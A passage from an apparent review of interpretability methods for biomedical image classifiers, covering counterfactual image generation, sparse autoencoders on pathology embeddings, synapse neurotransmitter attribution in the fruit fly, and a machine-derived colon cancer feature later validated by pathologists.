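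Joins between patches also cause artefacts. When Qin and colleagues generated neighbouring windows separately, seams appeared. Overlapping the windows reduced their measure of border discontinuity from 18.9 to 3.7. Adjusting a single unit of the sparse autoencoder also often produced unwanted changes or corrupted images. Qin and colleagues suggest that a large shift in the prediction without a coherent change in the tissue may mean that the classifier relies on stain or background texture. The shift could equally be a response to damage done by the generator, so as a control, the unedited image should go through the same redrawing process.

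As a check, Žigutytė and colleagues trained three separate classifiers on embeddings from other foundation models. On the altered images, the predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction, which would be unlikely if the alterations were noise tailored to a single network. However, all the classifiers had trained on the same slides, so they could share a shortcut based on which hospital a slide came from. A cue used only by the audited classifier would also fail this check, even though an auditor would want to find it.

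A generated image can look realistic without accurately explaining the prediction. Pathologists and a trainee mistook 41.7% of MoPaDi's images for real tissue, and *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that ophthalmology experts could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. An artefact that looks like normal tissue is harder to notice than an obvious smear. DeGrave and colleagues had dermatologists reject generated images with visible artefacts, and kept only photographs whose generated images passed for all five classifiers. From a set of 889 clinical photographs, they kept 92. Their conclusions therefore apply best to photographs that the generators handled well. They also retrained generators from scratch and found that the same attributes changed, so the findings are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

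Researchers can also make the opposite error and miss a feature because the generator can't draw it. DeGrave and colleagues had to improve their generator before it preserved hair, which they then found affected some classifiers. MoPaDi sometimes drew incomplete basement membranes, the thin layer under the glands. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not depend on that detail, but the generator may draw it badly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can redraw many real images without editing them and check whether the membrane remains and whether the classifier's scores stay the same.

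### Properties that change together

Even a perfect generator learns from images in which some properties occur together. If larger nuclei are usually brighter, the generator may make nuclei both larger and brighter, even though the classifier responds only to size. DeGrave and colleagues met this problem with the darker skin in their generated images. They could not tell whether the classifiers responded to skin tone, lighting or camera settings, because the generator may have changed these together.

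The number of pairs in which a property changes is a poor measure of its effect. Dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for the competition-style classifier, in 42% of its pairs. But in the direct test, the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, lowering its output by 0.17. A property may change often because it is easy to draw, easy to notice or common in the dataset.

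One remedy is to change a single property and measure the response, as in the colour test. This works only for properties that a program can edit reliably, and DeGrave and colleagues could not do it for irregular pigment networks. It is sometimes easier in microscopy, where a program can enlarge an outlined nucleus by 5% while preserving its average brightness, or brighten it without changing its outline. *CPathOGen* (2026) aims to control the position and shape of tissue structures separately in generated slides. Another option is to undo parts of a generated change and keep only those that affect the classifier's output, as in discriminative attribution and a method called QuAC.

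### Visible changes without a description

DeGrave and colleagues could record only what the dermatologists noticed and could put into words. They acknowledge that the dermatologists might miss a subtle change even if it strongly affects a classifier. They also reduced the weight on restoring the original image from 100 to 3, partly so that people could see the differences. A stronger change is easier to describe, but it may be larger than necessary to change the classifier's prediction.

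A sorting test would show whether viewers can't see the change or can't describe it. A viewer studies some labelled pairs of images, then sorts the images in new, unlabelled pairs by class. If the viewer can't do this, the change is effectively invisible. If the viewer can, but another person using only the viewer's written description can't, the change is visible but still has no adequate name.

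When people cannot name what changed between the two images in a pair, software can compute the usual cell measurements on both and look for one that shifts consistently across pairs. Because the pairs remove most of the natural variation between cells, a small shift is easier to find than in the original data, and researchers can then look for it in real cells. If no measurement shifts consistently, people may be able to point to the change in every pair and still have no way to measure it in a new image.

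## Finding concepts inside the network

A classifier that responds to a feature must compute some measure of that feature in every image. The measure is somewhere in the network's internal activity, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Several methods search these numbers for a unit or direction that tracks one visual property, then try to name that property.

### Directions for concepts chosen in advance

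Interpreting a network's internal numbers one at a time rarely works. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, inspected the 384 numbers that a foundation model computes for a patch of tissue. Number 27 was higher for larger cells, but also for less elongated cells and for purple rather than red backgrounds. Most of the other numbers also mixed several properties. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties than it has numbers, so it stores each property as a particular combination of many numbers, called a direction.

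**Concept activation vectors**, the basis of TCAV, find such a direction from a user's example images. An algorithm fits a flat boundary between the embeddings of patches that show the concept, such as large nuclei, and those of patches that do not. The vector $v$ at right angles to the boundary points towards the concept. The response of the class score $F$ to a small move of the embedding $h$ in that direction is

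$$S = \nabla_h F(h)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive. Users compare it with scores for vectors fitted to random sets of images, because a meaningless direction also gets a score.

As with the planted hospital tag, the method only tests concepts that somebody has thought of. The vector also reflects any other difference between the two sets of examples. If the patches with large nuclei are also more darkly stained, $v$ points partly towards dark stain.

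Le and colleagues found directions for measured quantities in a similar way. They fitted weighted sums of the 384 numbers in each patch's embedding to properties of the nucleus at the patch's centre. In breast cancer, the sums had a correlation of 0.68 with the nucleus's area and 0.88 with its colour saturation. The same weights for area gave a correlation of 0.62 in prostate cancer. The embeddings therefore encode nuclear size in a form that transfers between organs, although a classifier built on them may not use it.

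### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need a concept beforehand. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding $x$ as the activity $z$ of many units and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one unit adds to the embedding. There are usually far more units than numbers in the embedding: Qin and colleagues used 12,288 units for embeddings of 1,536 numbers. Training minimises the average over all images of

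$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to have many active units.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and three units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two units can together rebuild the embedding (0.6, 0.8) exactly, with activities of 0.6 and 0.8 and a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. The third unit can rebuild it alone, with an activity of 1 and a penalty of $\lambda$, so training favours the one-unit description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces this approach to research from the 1990s that described natural images as sums of a few basic patterns.

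The autoencoder's training objective does not refer to biology. If large nuclei are always darkly stained in the training images, one unit for the combination gives a lower loss than two separate units. Like an image generator, the autoencoder then has difficulty separating properties that change together.

Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, applied the idea to two foundation models trained on Cell Painting images of cells with disabled genes. They began with a standard autoencoder that keeps the 100 strongest units for each image. Of its 8,192 units, 7,640 were almost never active. They then replaced the encoder with a search that picks the five directions closest to the embedding, subtracts their contribution and repeats this on the remainder, for up to 20 rounds. This left only 55 units almost never active. They also rescaled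 the embeddings to reduce differences already present among untreated cells, such as those due to the cell cycle. This raised the number of such units to 341 but made the others more informative.

To see what the units responded to, the team compared how often each unit was active for each label with how often it was active for all the others. The difference was at least 20 percentage points for at least one cell type in 455 units, for at least one group of genes with related functions in 37 units, and for at least one experimental batch in 77 units. An autoencoder can therefore pick up laboratory artefacts as well as biology.

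The reconstructed embeddings kept almost all the information about cell type but lost a substantial part of the information needed to distinguish many genetic changes. Donhauser and colleagues call the units "clearly incomplete" for subtle changes, which are the ones biologists most need help with. The training objective may be part of the cause, because a small difference between cells adds little to the squared error.

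### How units get their labels

Researchers usually label a unit by sorting the images by its activity and writing down what the strongest examples have in common. Le and colleagues labelled units this way after training an autoencoder on 665,090 patches from breast, lung and prostate cancers. They illustrate twelve units, including red blood cells, mucus, vertical fibres, blur and surgical ink. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that a language model can also write the labels. In their experiments on medical scans, ten units recovered up to 87.8% of the performance of the full embeddings, so the list of labels to check can be short.

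In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 units on 41,906 images of single blood cells. About 57% of the units were never active, and roughly 2,900 were active strongly enough to be of interest. An expert with about 15 years of experience reviewed 50 of these. The paper reports that the units captured relevant features, but it does not report how many of the 50 had a clear meaning.

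The team also selected the 100 units that differed most between two genetic subtypes of leukaemia, 50 for each subtype. Experts judged that 32 of the 50 units for one subtype showed features specific to it, such as large immature cells with segmented nuclei, but only 10 of the 50 for the other subtype did. The remaining 58 could reflect unfamiliar biology or differences in staining. They could also reflect chance, because the team picked the largest differences among thousands of units.

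*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) named units using expert drawings instead of top examples. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by its architecture, from pattern 3, with well-formed glands, to pattern 5, where the glands have disappeared. Panels of three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands on small discs of tissue. The team trained the autoencoder further to predict, from as few units as possible, what fraction of the panel had marked each structure at each point. They then named each unit that remained in use for a structure after that structure. This makes the labels less subjective, but the extra training also altered the units to fit the names.

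| Study | Units | Units that experts examined or named | Left without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, tumour patches | 3,072 | 12 illustrated | Not counted |
| Dasdelen and colleagues, blood cells | 49,152 | 50 sampled, and 100 linked to leukaemia subtypes | Nearly all |
| Donhauser and colleagues, Cell Painting | 8,192 | A few examples | Not counted |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues, prostate tissue | 2,048 | 69 named from outlines | 1,979 |

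None of these studies measured whether two experts, working separately, would give a unit the same label.

### Names from a fixed vocabulary

Another approach starts with the names. SCOPE, which Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) present in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, uses 989 terms that software collected from the captions of educational pathology videos. A vision–language model, trained on matching images and captions, turns both tissue patches and terms into vectors in the same space. SCOPE then expresses the embedding of a whole slide as a sum of a few terms, about 25 by default, using the same combination of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Because the final layer of the classifier is linear, its score splits exactly into

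$$F = \sum_k u_k\,(c_k\cdot w) + \rho + b$$

where $u_k$ is the amount of term $k$ in the slide, $c_k$ is the term's vector, $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and constant, and $\rho$ is the contribution of everything the terms fail to reconstruct. A language model turns the average contributions for a class into a short description.

To test the descriptions, Lazard and colleagues chose seven tasks with well-known visual differences, such as telling apart two types of lung cancer. They used a second prompt to have the same language model compare each description with a reference that a pathologist had approved. This gave an F1 score, which is high when most of the description is in the reference and most of the reference is in the description. A pathologist also graded 47 descriptions, and these grades correlated with the F1 scores at 0.87.

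| How the terms were chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| Similarity between each patch and all 989 terms | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms per patch | 0.31 |
| Sparse sum for each patch | 0.47 |
| Sparse sum for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Choosing terms by similarity alone did no better than choosing them at random, because many unrelated terms have similar vectors and so score highly together. But in a sparse sum, once one term accounts for part of the embedding, a term with a nearly identical vector adds nothing and gets a weight close to zero.

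The competition can still produce the wrong word. The vectors for "clear nucleus" and "corps rond", an abnormal cell seen in some skin diseases, were almost identical. The most common error was a term that made no sense for the organ. Replacing the vision–language model with either of two alternatives reduced the F1 score to 0.27 or 0.22. The classifiers remained accurate, so a classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the words describing it are right.

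The F1 score measures agreement with textbooks, so a classifier that ignored the textbook features would get a low score even if the description of it were perfectly faithful. For a feature with no established term, SCOPE would have to use the nearest available words or leave the feature in $\rho$. Dropping $\rho$ reduced the classifiers' average AUC by only 2 points, so little of what they used on these tasks lay outside the span of the terms. But a combination of ill-fitting terms can also reproduce an embedding, so the small drop doesn't show that the terms were correct.

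Lazard and colleagues produced 34 descriptions for 26 molecular tasks whose visual signs are mostly unknown. For head and neck tumours with HPV, the description includes solid nests of small dark cells and dense immune cells, which fits earlier findings. It also includes surface crusting and a pattern typical of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The team treats all 34 descriptions as hypotheses.

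### Pictures of what the network represents

Some methods draw a picture of a concept instead of naming it. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested two of these methods on classifiers built on the pathology foundation model UNI. A **class visualisation** starts as a random image, which software adjusts over 8,192 steps to maximise the score of one class. An **activation atlas** covers many patterns at once. Software arranges the internal activity for all training patches on a plane, with similar patches close together, and divides the plane into a grid. It then averages the activity in each square and generates an image that reproduces that average.

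Four pathologists assigned real and generated images to classes or marked them as uncertain. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For nine types of colorectal tissue, kappa was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas images and 0.31 on class visualisations. If all nine types were equally common, two pathologists would give the same answer about 78% of the time at a kappa of 0.75 and about 39% of the time at 0.31. On atlas images of cancers, kappa was 0.82 for broad groups but 0.11 for finer subclasses, which pathologists also found hard to tell apart in real images.

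A person who recognises a generated image as muscle still does not know which property of muscle the classifier uses. Gustav and colleagues also warn against treating the images as accurate pictures of how the model decides. The atlas images are averages over many patches, so they may not match any real tissue.

For single cells, a team at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) developed MorphoGenie, which learns "a small set of reusable visual building blocks" such as cell size (Technology Networks, *AI tool reveals hidden cell patterns*). The paper, by Sreeramachandra Murthy, Tsia and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Communications* in December 2025 (HKU, *Generalizable Morphological Profiling of Cells by Interpretable Unsupervised Learning*, 2026). Sreeramachandra Murthy argues that cell images contain much more than conventional measurements can easily describe (LabMedica, *Interpretable AI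 Reveals Hidden Cellular Features from Microscopy Images*).

Some methods learn a few building blocks instead of the thousands of units a sparse autoencoder uses. A common one, the β-VAE, compresses each image into a short code and penalises codes whose numbers depend on one another. Changing one number and redrawing the cell then shows what that number controls. *Unsupervised Variational-Autoencoder-Based Analysis of Morphological Representations in Magnetic-Nanoparticle-Treated Macrophages* applies this procedure to immune cells. It ranks the numbers by how much they differ between treated and untreated cells, then varies the top-ranked ones and redraws the cells.

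The numbers in a model's code can be independent without each matching a single property. Suppose size and brightness vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Their sum and difference are then also independent, so a model could encode those instead, but changing either number would change both size and brightness. Extra information can determine which code to prefer, and *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) uses a weakly supervised method for this reason.

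### When a label is wrong

A unit's label is meant to describe all the images in which the unit is active, but people usually choose it after looking at only a few. If a unit is active in 10,000 patches, the 16 that activate it most strongly are 0.16% of them. Those 16 could all show dividing cells while most of the others show dark, compact nuclei of any kind. A better test measures the labelled property in images that were not used to choose the label. In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, for example, the activity of individual units correlated strongly with counts of plasma cells and lymphocytes.

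Zafeiriou and colleagues tested their labels on 203 discs that they had not used for labelling. They checked whether the structure in each unit's label was also the one that pathologists had marked most disproportionately where the unit was active. The two matched for all 16 units labelled as well-formed glands and 20 of 24 labelled as cribriform glands, but for only 3 of 12 labelled as solid groups of tumour cells and 1 of 5 labelled as comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a tumour-filled gland). Most units with the last two labels were also assigned to cords, thin rows of tumour cells that often occur in the same areas.

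Where a unit is active in an image can also contradict the obvious label. Donhauser and colleagues studied a unit linked to the loss of genes that hold cells together. Its strongest images show small, bright, isolated cells. In five of these images, an expert identified 31 cells that looked unaffected, and the unit's heatmap was dark over 27 of them. But the heatmap was brightest in rings around the affected cells, where a normal, spread-out cell would have had actin, and it was about as strong over the empty background as over the affected cells. "Small round cells" would therefore be a poor label, and "missing cell material" may be closer. The heatmaps for some other genes also highlighted areas without cells.

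Labels can also depend on the training run. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn different units. In the blood-cell study, the number of strongly active units also depended on the settings. It ranged from about 1,700 to 3,500 across autoencoder sizes and from 85 to more than 15,000 across network layers, so it does not measure how many visual features blood cells have.

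Combined maps are more stable. Zafeiriou and colleagues added up the activity of all the units with the same label and compared the resulting maps across seven runs, three of which started from separately trained autoencoders. For five of the six structures, the AUC against the pathologists' outlines changed by less than 0.01. For the sixth, comedonecrosis, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. But each run used the outlines to choose and adjust its units, which would help make the maps agree. The experiment also doesn't show whether the 1,979 unnamed units are stable across runs.

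A correctly labelled unit may still have no effect on the prediction. To test this, Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named units for each pattern to zero and recorded how much less tissue the grading network assigned to that pattern. On 100 slides, the reductions were 98% for pattern 3, 54% for pattern 4 and 88% for pattern 5. They repeated this for each pattern with 20 random sets of unnamed units, matched to the named units in number and in how often they were active. None of these sets reduced the tissue assigned to the pattern by more than 15%.

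The grading network clearly depends on the named units, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret because the random sets were not matched for activity. On tumour tissue, the 69 named units typically accounted for 42% of all activity, so removing them may take away much more of the input than removing a random set. The labels also overlap. Removing the five comedonecrosis units eliminated 65% of pattern 5, but most of those units also respond to cords, so the network may not use dead tissue at all. Nearly half of pattern 4 remained after all its named units were removed, so part of the evidence for it must be in unnamed units.

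### Measuring a unit without a name

Unlabelled units can be useful for measurement. Dasdelen and colleagues described each leukaemia patient by how often each unit was active in the patient's cells. A simple classifier using these counts distinguished four genetic subtypes and healthy donors about as well as a full deep-learning model, although most of the units were unlabelled. *MorphoFeatures for unsupervised exploration of cell types, tissues, and organs* describes a similar result with electron microscopy of a whole animal. Its learned features had no predefined meaning, but grouping cells by them produced clusters with distinct and coherent gene activity. The gene data came from a separate atlas, so the clusters are unlikely to be imaging artefacts.

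With the malaria smears, biologists could look for a unit that is more active in infected patients, fix the weights of both networks and measure the unit's activity in new patients. They could test whether this activity rises with the amount of parasite DNA or falls after treatment, all without naming what the unit detects. If the relationship held in several laboratories, it would be a scientific result, because it would show that infection changes the appearance of blood in a repeatable way.

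Such a measurement would still depend on the network. Another laboratory would need the same weights, and retraining the autoencoder might not produce the same unit. The scanner can also affect the result. When Zafeiriou and colleagues analysed the same biopsies on three scanners, the named units accounted for 38% of the activity in tumour tissue on two of them and 31% on the third. It is also harder to rule out that an unlabelled unit tracks a confounder. A doctor who sees a unit labelled "pale cells" will think of anaemia and check for it, but wouldn't know which alternative explanation to test for a unit known only by its number.

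## Features that were named and then measured

Few studies have named a feature and then measured it in new images. One of the fullest examples involves a network that identifies which neurotransmitter a synapse in the fruit fly brain releases, which experts cannot do from the same images.

### Synapses that look alike

A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another. The sending neuron stores neurotransmitter in small bubbles called vesicles and releases it into the cleft, the narrow gap between the two cells. In flies, a dense structure called a T-bar marks the release site. The transmitter largely determines whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, but electron microscope images show only the synapse's structure, not its transmitter. In larger animals, experts can distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses by the shape of the vesicles or the symmetry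 of the synapse, but they cannot do so reliably in insects. Laboratory methods that identify the transmitter can take weeks per cell type and have covered only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the fly's central brain.

Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, started with cell types whose transmitter other laboratories had already identified. They found neurons of these types in images of a whole fly brain and labelled every synapse of each neuron with its type's known transmitter. This produced about 211,600 labelled synapses for six transmitters: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, dopamine, serotonin and octopamine.

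The network receives a cube of image data 640 nanometres wide, centred on one synapse. On neurons absent from the training data, its accuracy averaged 87% across the six transmitters, compared with 17% for guessing. Taking a majority vote over each neuron's synapses raised accuracy to 94%. Accuracy stayed high when the team excluded whole brain regions or developmental lineages from training. In the optic lobe, which had contributed little to the training data, the network correctly labelled 96% of about 29,000 neurons that use acetylcholine. It was poor at recognising serotonin, for which the training data contained only five neurons. For the common transmitters, though, the results leave little doubt that the transmitter has a visible effect on the synapse.

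### A translated synapse as the baseline

Existing attribution methods didn't show what that trace looks like. The areas they highlighted were large and varied from image to image, and Eckstein and colleagues could not interpret them. They suspect the methods picked up distractors such as the synapse's orientation, the section's thickness or differences in brightness.

More readable maps might not have been enough to identify the feature. In *Automatic classification and neurotransmitter prediction of synapses in electron microscopy* (2022), Zhang, Shailja and colleagues trained a network to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses in the larva of a sea squirt, where people also see no difference. Their Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network relied on vesicles for inhibitory synapses and on the cell boundary for excitatory ones. But each square of the underlying grid is about 120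 nanometres across, enough for several vesicles, and the team did not measure whether the vesicles differ in size, number or darkness.

*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) compares each synapse image with a version altered so that the synapse appears to use another transmitter. A CycleGAN produces the altered version. It has two image generators, one for each direction, trained together so that translating an image to the other transmitter and back restores the original. This training tends to leave unchanged the features that both classes share, such as the angle of the synapse. Each pair of transmitters needs its own CycleGAN, so six transmitters require 15. In the synapse study, the team kept a translation only if the classifier gave the real image a score of at least 0.8 for its true transmitter and the translated image at least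 0.8 for the new one.

An attribution method then uses the translated image in place of the usual black baseline. Let $x_R$ be the real image, $x_C$ the translated one and $f_j$ the score of the new class. For Integrated Gradients, the attribution of pixel $k$ is

$$a_k = (x_C - x_R)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j\big(x_R + \alpha\,(x_C - x_R)\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

A pixel that is the same in both images scores zero, which removes most of the distractors. The synapse study applied the same idea to DeepLIFT, which compares how strongly each unit of the network responds to the two images instead of adding up gradients.

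Finally, software looks for the smallest region that switches the class. Every cut-off on the attribution map defines a mask $m$, which is 1 for pixels above the cut-off and 0 elsewhere. Copying the masked pixels from the real image into the translated one gives a hybrid:

$$x_H = m\cdot x_R + (1-m)\cdot x_C$$

With $|m|$ for the share of the image that the mask covers and $f_i$ for the score of the original class, the software chooses the mask that minimises

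$$|m| - \big(f_i(x_H) - f_i(x_C)\big)$$

For example, a mask that covers 5% of the image and restores 0.80 of the score gets −0.75, which is better than the −0.65 for a mask that covers 30% and restores 0.95. The software also blurs the mask's edges so that the classifier is less likely to react to a seam. The result is a small patch of a synapse that a biologist can compare before and after the change.

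Averaging the restored score over all mask sizes gives a number, usually between 0 and 1, for comparing attribution methods. On the synapse images, the results were:

| Attribution method | Ordinary version | With the translated image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.62 |

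A random map scored 0.41. The comparison with the ordinary versions favours the versions in the last column, because swapping pixels has an effect only where the two images differ, and the ordinary versions do not use the second image. A fairer baseline is the plain difference between the two images, which doesn't involve the classifier and scored 0.63. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients clearly beat this baseline, but Grad-CAM did not. The two that beat it must have filtered out some changes that the generator made but that were unnecessary for the classification.

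### Measuring clefts, T-bars and vesicles

To name the differences, Eckstein and colleagues ranked the image pairs by mask size and inspected the 40 pairs with the smallest masks for each combination of transmitters. They recorded a difference only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For instance, turning a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse brightened the cleft, and the reverse translation darkened it. This rule screens out anything the generators do to every image, such as blurring it. However, the ranking favours compact features, such as a change in the cleft. A faint change spread over the whole cell needs a large mask, so it would rank far down the list.

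The team found at least one difference for every pair of transmitters. They then tested the differences between acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA on 222 real synapse images. Annotators outlined the structures without knowing which transmitter the classifier had predicted.

| Structure | Number measured | Difference found in real images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft | 219 | Brighter with acetylcholine than with GABA or glutamate | ≤ 0.0001 |
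| T-bar | 222 | Darker with glutamate than with acetylcholine | ≤ 0.001 |
| Vesicles | 4,264 | Larger with glutamate than with GABA | ≤ 0.001 |

The difference in vesicle diameter is less than one pixel (4 nanometres), so it would be nearly impossible to notice without paired images. Such a small difference also fits the network's errors. The network confused glutamate and GABA more often than any other pair, and a network trained on a second brain, imaged with 8-nanometre pixels, was more likely to mistake glutamate for GABA. But the two datasets also differed in staining, sample preparation and the quality of the synapse labels, any of which could explain the increase in mistakes.

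The p-value for the vesicles is probably too small, because the test treats vesicles from the same synapse as independent. The 1,153 glutamate vesicles came from about 62 synapses, or about 19 per synapse. If vesicles in the same synapse had a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,153 would be about as informative as 420 independent ones. The measurements are also limited to one fly. Repeating them in another animal would be the most useful next step, and suitable images exist. For example, *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025) reports predictions for about 7 million synapses in the optic lobe, made with a retrained version of the classifier that includes histamine as a seventh transmitter.

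### How much of the accuracy the names explain

Eckstein and colleagues also tested whether the named features were enough to identify the transmitter. They trained a logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum, on three of the measured features in 80% of 219 synapses and tested it on the rest. Its balanced accuracy for the three transmitters was 0.52, compared with 0.33 for guessing. They conclude that their list of features is incomplete.

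If the network's accuracy on these three transmitters is close to its overall 87%, the measured features give about a third of the network's improvement over guessing. The test set contained only about 44 synapses, so the features' result of 52% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 37% to 67%.

The low accuracy is consistent with the small p-values. With 84 acetylcholine and 61 glutamate clefts, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations is enough for a p-value of 0.0001. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen acetylcholine cleft is brighter than a randomly chosen glutamate cleft only about 68% of the time. A feature can therefore be real and interesting but of little use for classifying a single synapse.

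A weak cue could still help classify neurons, because a vote over many synapses can make up for its weakness, as voting did for the wells of Parkinson's neurons. Measuring clefts, T-bars and vesicles in many synapses of the same neurons would show how much voting helps.

Some of the missing accuracy may come from features that the method could not find. The network with 87% accuracy uses image cubes, but the team used flat images for the CycleGANs and for the classifier they retrained to check them. They therefore could not have named a feature that is visible only in depth. The three measurements are also crude. For instance, the average brightness of a cleft leaves out its length and outline, and a network could use both.

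### Kenyon cells and a persistent error

QuAC (quantitative attribution with counterfactuals), a successor to this method, replaces the 15 CycleGANs with a single generator for all classes. *What's in a QuAC?*, by Funke Lab, the group behind the synapse classifier, explains how it works. For each attribution method, the software tries 100 cut-offs and pastes the masked part of the generated image into the real one. The resulting counterfactual is a real synapse with one small alteration. People then inspect the counterfactuals in order of score, starting with those in which a small alteration changed the prediction the most. Funke Lab's *QuAC* project page also describes a test on synthetic images with known differences in how much protein had clumped together in cells.

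One use of QuAC was to investigate the classifier's most conspicuous error. Kenyon cells, which belong to the fly's system for processing smells, release acetylcholine, but the classifier labelled 99.9% of them as dopamine neurons in both brains. People who use the predictions have to correct this themselves. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, for instance, changed the label for these cells to acetylcholine.

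Eckstein and colleagues had kept Kenyon cells out of the training data because the cells' synapses are unusual and probably also release other signalling molecules. The team considered whether the network wrongly predicted dopamine for these cells because nearby dopamine synapses were intruding into the image cubes. If so, the error should be more common on the cells' axons, which lie among many dopamine neurons, than on their dendrites, where such neurons are sparse. But in the whole-brain images, the network predicted dopamine for 77% of axons and 95% of dendrites. Another explanation is harder to rule out. The training cubes around real dopamine synapses may often have contained parts of neighbouring Kenyon cells, so the network could have learned to associate the appearance of Kenyon cells with dopamine.

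Funke Lab used QuAC to alter images of Kenyon cell synapses until the classifier labelled them as acetylcholine, then annotated the changes in 100 high-scoring examples. Three of the common changes also separate dopamine from acetylcholine in synapses the classifier labels correctly. Funke Lab concludes that Kenyon cells do look dopaminergic, at least compared with the training data. This reasonably describes how the classifier behaves, but it doesn't establish why. If Kenyon cells were often in the background of the dopamine images, the same features would appear in both comparisons.

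One of the features, cleft length, can be checked without the classifier. A fly synapse can have several receiving neurons, and synapses with longer clefts tend to have more. The fly's wiring diagram already records these partners, so the group proposes counting them for acetylcholine neurons, dopamine neurons and Kenyon cells. If Kenyon cells matched the dopamine neurons, the resemblance would be in the synapses themselves, but if they matched the other acetylcholine neurons, this part of the explanation would be wrong.

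### Tumour cells next to fat

In colon cancer, pathologists have learned to score a feature that software found. For *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a model on slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of the disease. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 in two validation groups. Standard clinical information, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variance in the model's scores.

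The team therefore used software to sort small patches of tissue into clusters by visual similarity. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's slides, as measured by the software, explained 73% to 80% of the variance in the model's predictions. That figure is for all the clusters together. In the cluster most strongly linked to high scores, clumps of poorly differentiated tumour cells lay next to fat. The team named this the tumour adipose feature, and people could recognise it with an accuracy of 87% to 95.5%. Its share of the explained variance should not be taken as 73% to 80%.

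In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio and colleagues tested the feature without the model. Two pathologists scored it by eye on slides from 258 patients at a different hospital and found it in 120. Among patients with the same tumour stage, those with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of those without it. When the feature was widespread, the ratio was 1.87. Comparing patients at the same stage is important because a tumour usually reaches the surrounding fat only after growing through much of the bowel wall, so the feature could otherwise have been just a sign of how deep the tumour had grown. The pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90% of cases (kappa 0.69).

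Other pathologists had independently described a very similar sign, SARIFA, in which tumour cells at the advancing edge touch fat cells. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared SARIFA with the machine-derived feature and found that the two largely coincide. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, links this contact to worse outcomes, although all the studies it includes were retrospective. Those studies recorded only whether the contact was present, which may discard useful information if risk rises with the amount of contact, as the machine-derived feature suggests.

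This is stronger evidence about the disease than the fly study provides about synapses, because pathologists confirmed the feature in new patients and related it to survival. It is weaker evidence about the model, because a pathologist's score would predict survival whether or not Wulczyn and colleagues' model relied on fat. Removing the patches with the feature from each slide and running the model again would show how much its predictions depend on them.

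The feature is also unlikely to fully explain models of this kind. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined the risk scores of more than 4,000 patients from four groups. Direct contact between tumour and fat was more common in high-risk tumours, but so were two signs that pathologists already knew: poor differentiation and tumour budding, in which single cells or small clusters break away from the tumour's edge.

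A feature's name can be less exact than it sounds. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) found that the cluster most strongly associated with spread to the lymph nodes contained inflammatory cells and fat, with only occasional tumour cells. This cluster resembles the tumour adipose feature but is not identical to it. According to the paper, a machine-made cluster may mix several appearances, and then no precise definition would fit all its patches. A pathologist who scores "tumour next to fat" may therefore measure only the most recognisable part of the cluster.

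### Fourteen guesses about the retina

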